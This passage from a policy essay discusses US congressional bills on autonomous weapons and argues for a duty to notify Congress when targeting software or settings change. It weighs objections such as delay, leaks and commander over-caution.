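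Three of the bills partly address this problem. Slotkin's would require notice if the algorithms of a weapon with a waiver changed substantially. Kelly's would require retesting after "any significant software update or change in operational environment", but only for weapons that can operate without human supervision. The Coons–Reed bill would require whatever testing of later changes the Pentagon's test director considers appropriate. Under the Kelly and Coons–Reed bills, the Pentagon could keep the results to itself.

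A notification duty should treat every new software version as a possible trigger. Before loading a new version, engineers would replay the same recorded traffic through it and the old version at the same settings. They would then compare the number of civilian boats wrongly treated as eligible targets with the baseline in the last notice. In this example the number rises by 400%, so a notice is due. One version may go to all 40 units at once, in which case a single notice could cover them all if it stated the effect at each base.

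The danger can grow even when nobody changes the weapon. If a new marina doubles civilian traffic to 40,000 boats a month, the number of boats at risk doubles too, and more speedboats could also raise the error rate. The navy should therefore recalculate the figure on a fixed schedule, perhaps quarterly, as well as after each change.

### What the military would object to

The most obvious objection to a duty to notify is that it would cause delay. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Senator Coons's office, answers that human oversight is "not a brake on adoption". That may be true of buying weapons over several years, but it is less convincing to a commander in fog. The better answer is that most notices would come after the change and take little work. Settings are already in a file, so software could produce the notice from the log, and an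 officer would only have to add the reason. Beyer's bill would at least produce some evidence about delay, because it would require the Pentagon to report how often the new rules had delayed the use of force.

Leaks are a more serious worry with a stream of notices than with one secret document. A spy who read a year of notices from 40 units could learn which bases loosen their settings in fog, and perhaps which feel most threatened. Congress already receives notice of secret lethal and cyber operations within 48 hours, so it has some practice with sensitive notices, but that doesn't justify putting everything in one place. The notice could carry fingerprints and the estimated effects in broad bands, while the exact values stayed at the base, where reviewers could read them. This would reduce, but not eliminate, what an enemy could learn from a stolen notice.

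Officers might also object that Congress should not interfere in a commander's decisions. But a commander who notifies Congress after a change doesn't need its permission and keeps all of their authority. A waiting period is harder to reconcile with command in wartime, which is a good reason to limit it to a few changes. Presidents would probably still claim the right to withhold some notices, as they do with other reports.

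The more difficult version of this objection is that the duty could make commanders too cautious about loosening settings. If loosening a setting brings questions from Congress and tightening it does not, some commanders will leave the score at 0.95 when 0.85 would have been right, and sailors on the pier could die as a result. Including the number of missed attackers in the notice would help, because readers could see what the commander gained from the change. Including large tightenings in the quarterly totals would also help. Some commanders would probably still hesitate, which is a drawback of the duty.

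A duty to notify changes has some precedent in the military. Commanders already have to tell the Secretary of Defense when they restrict the force that the Secretary has approved, and a new law would also require them to report changes that put more civilians at risk.
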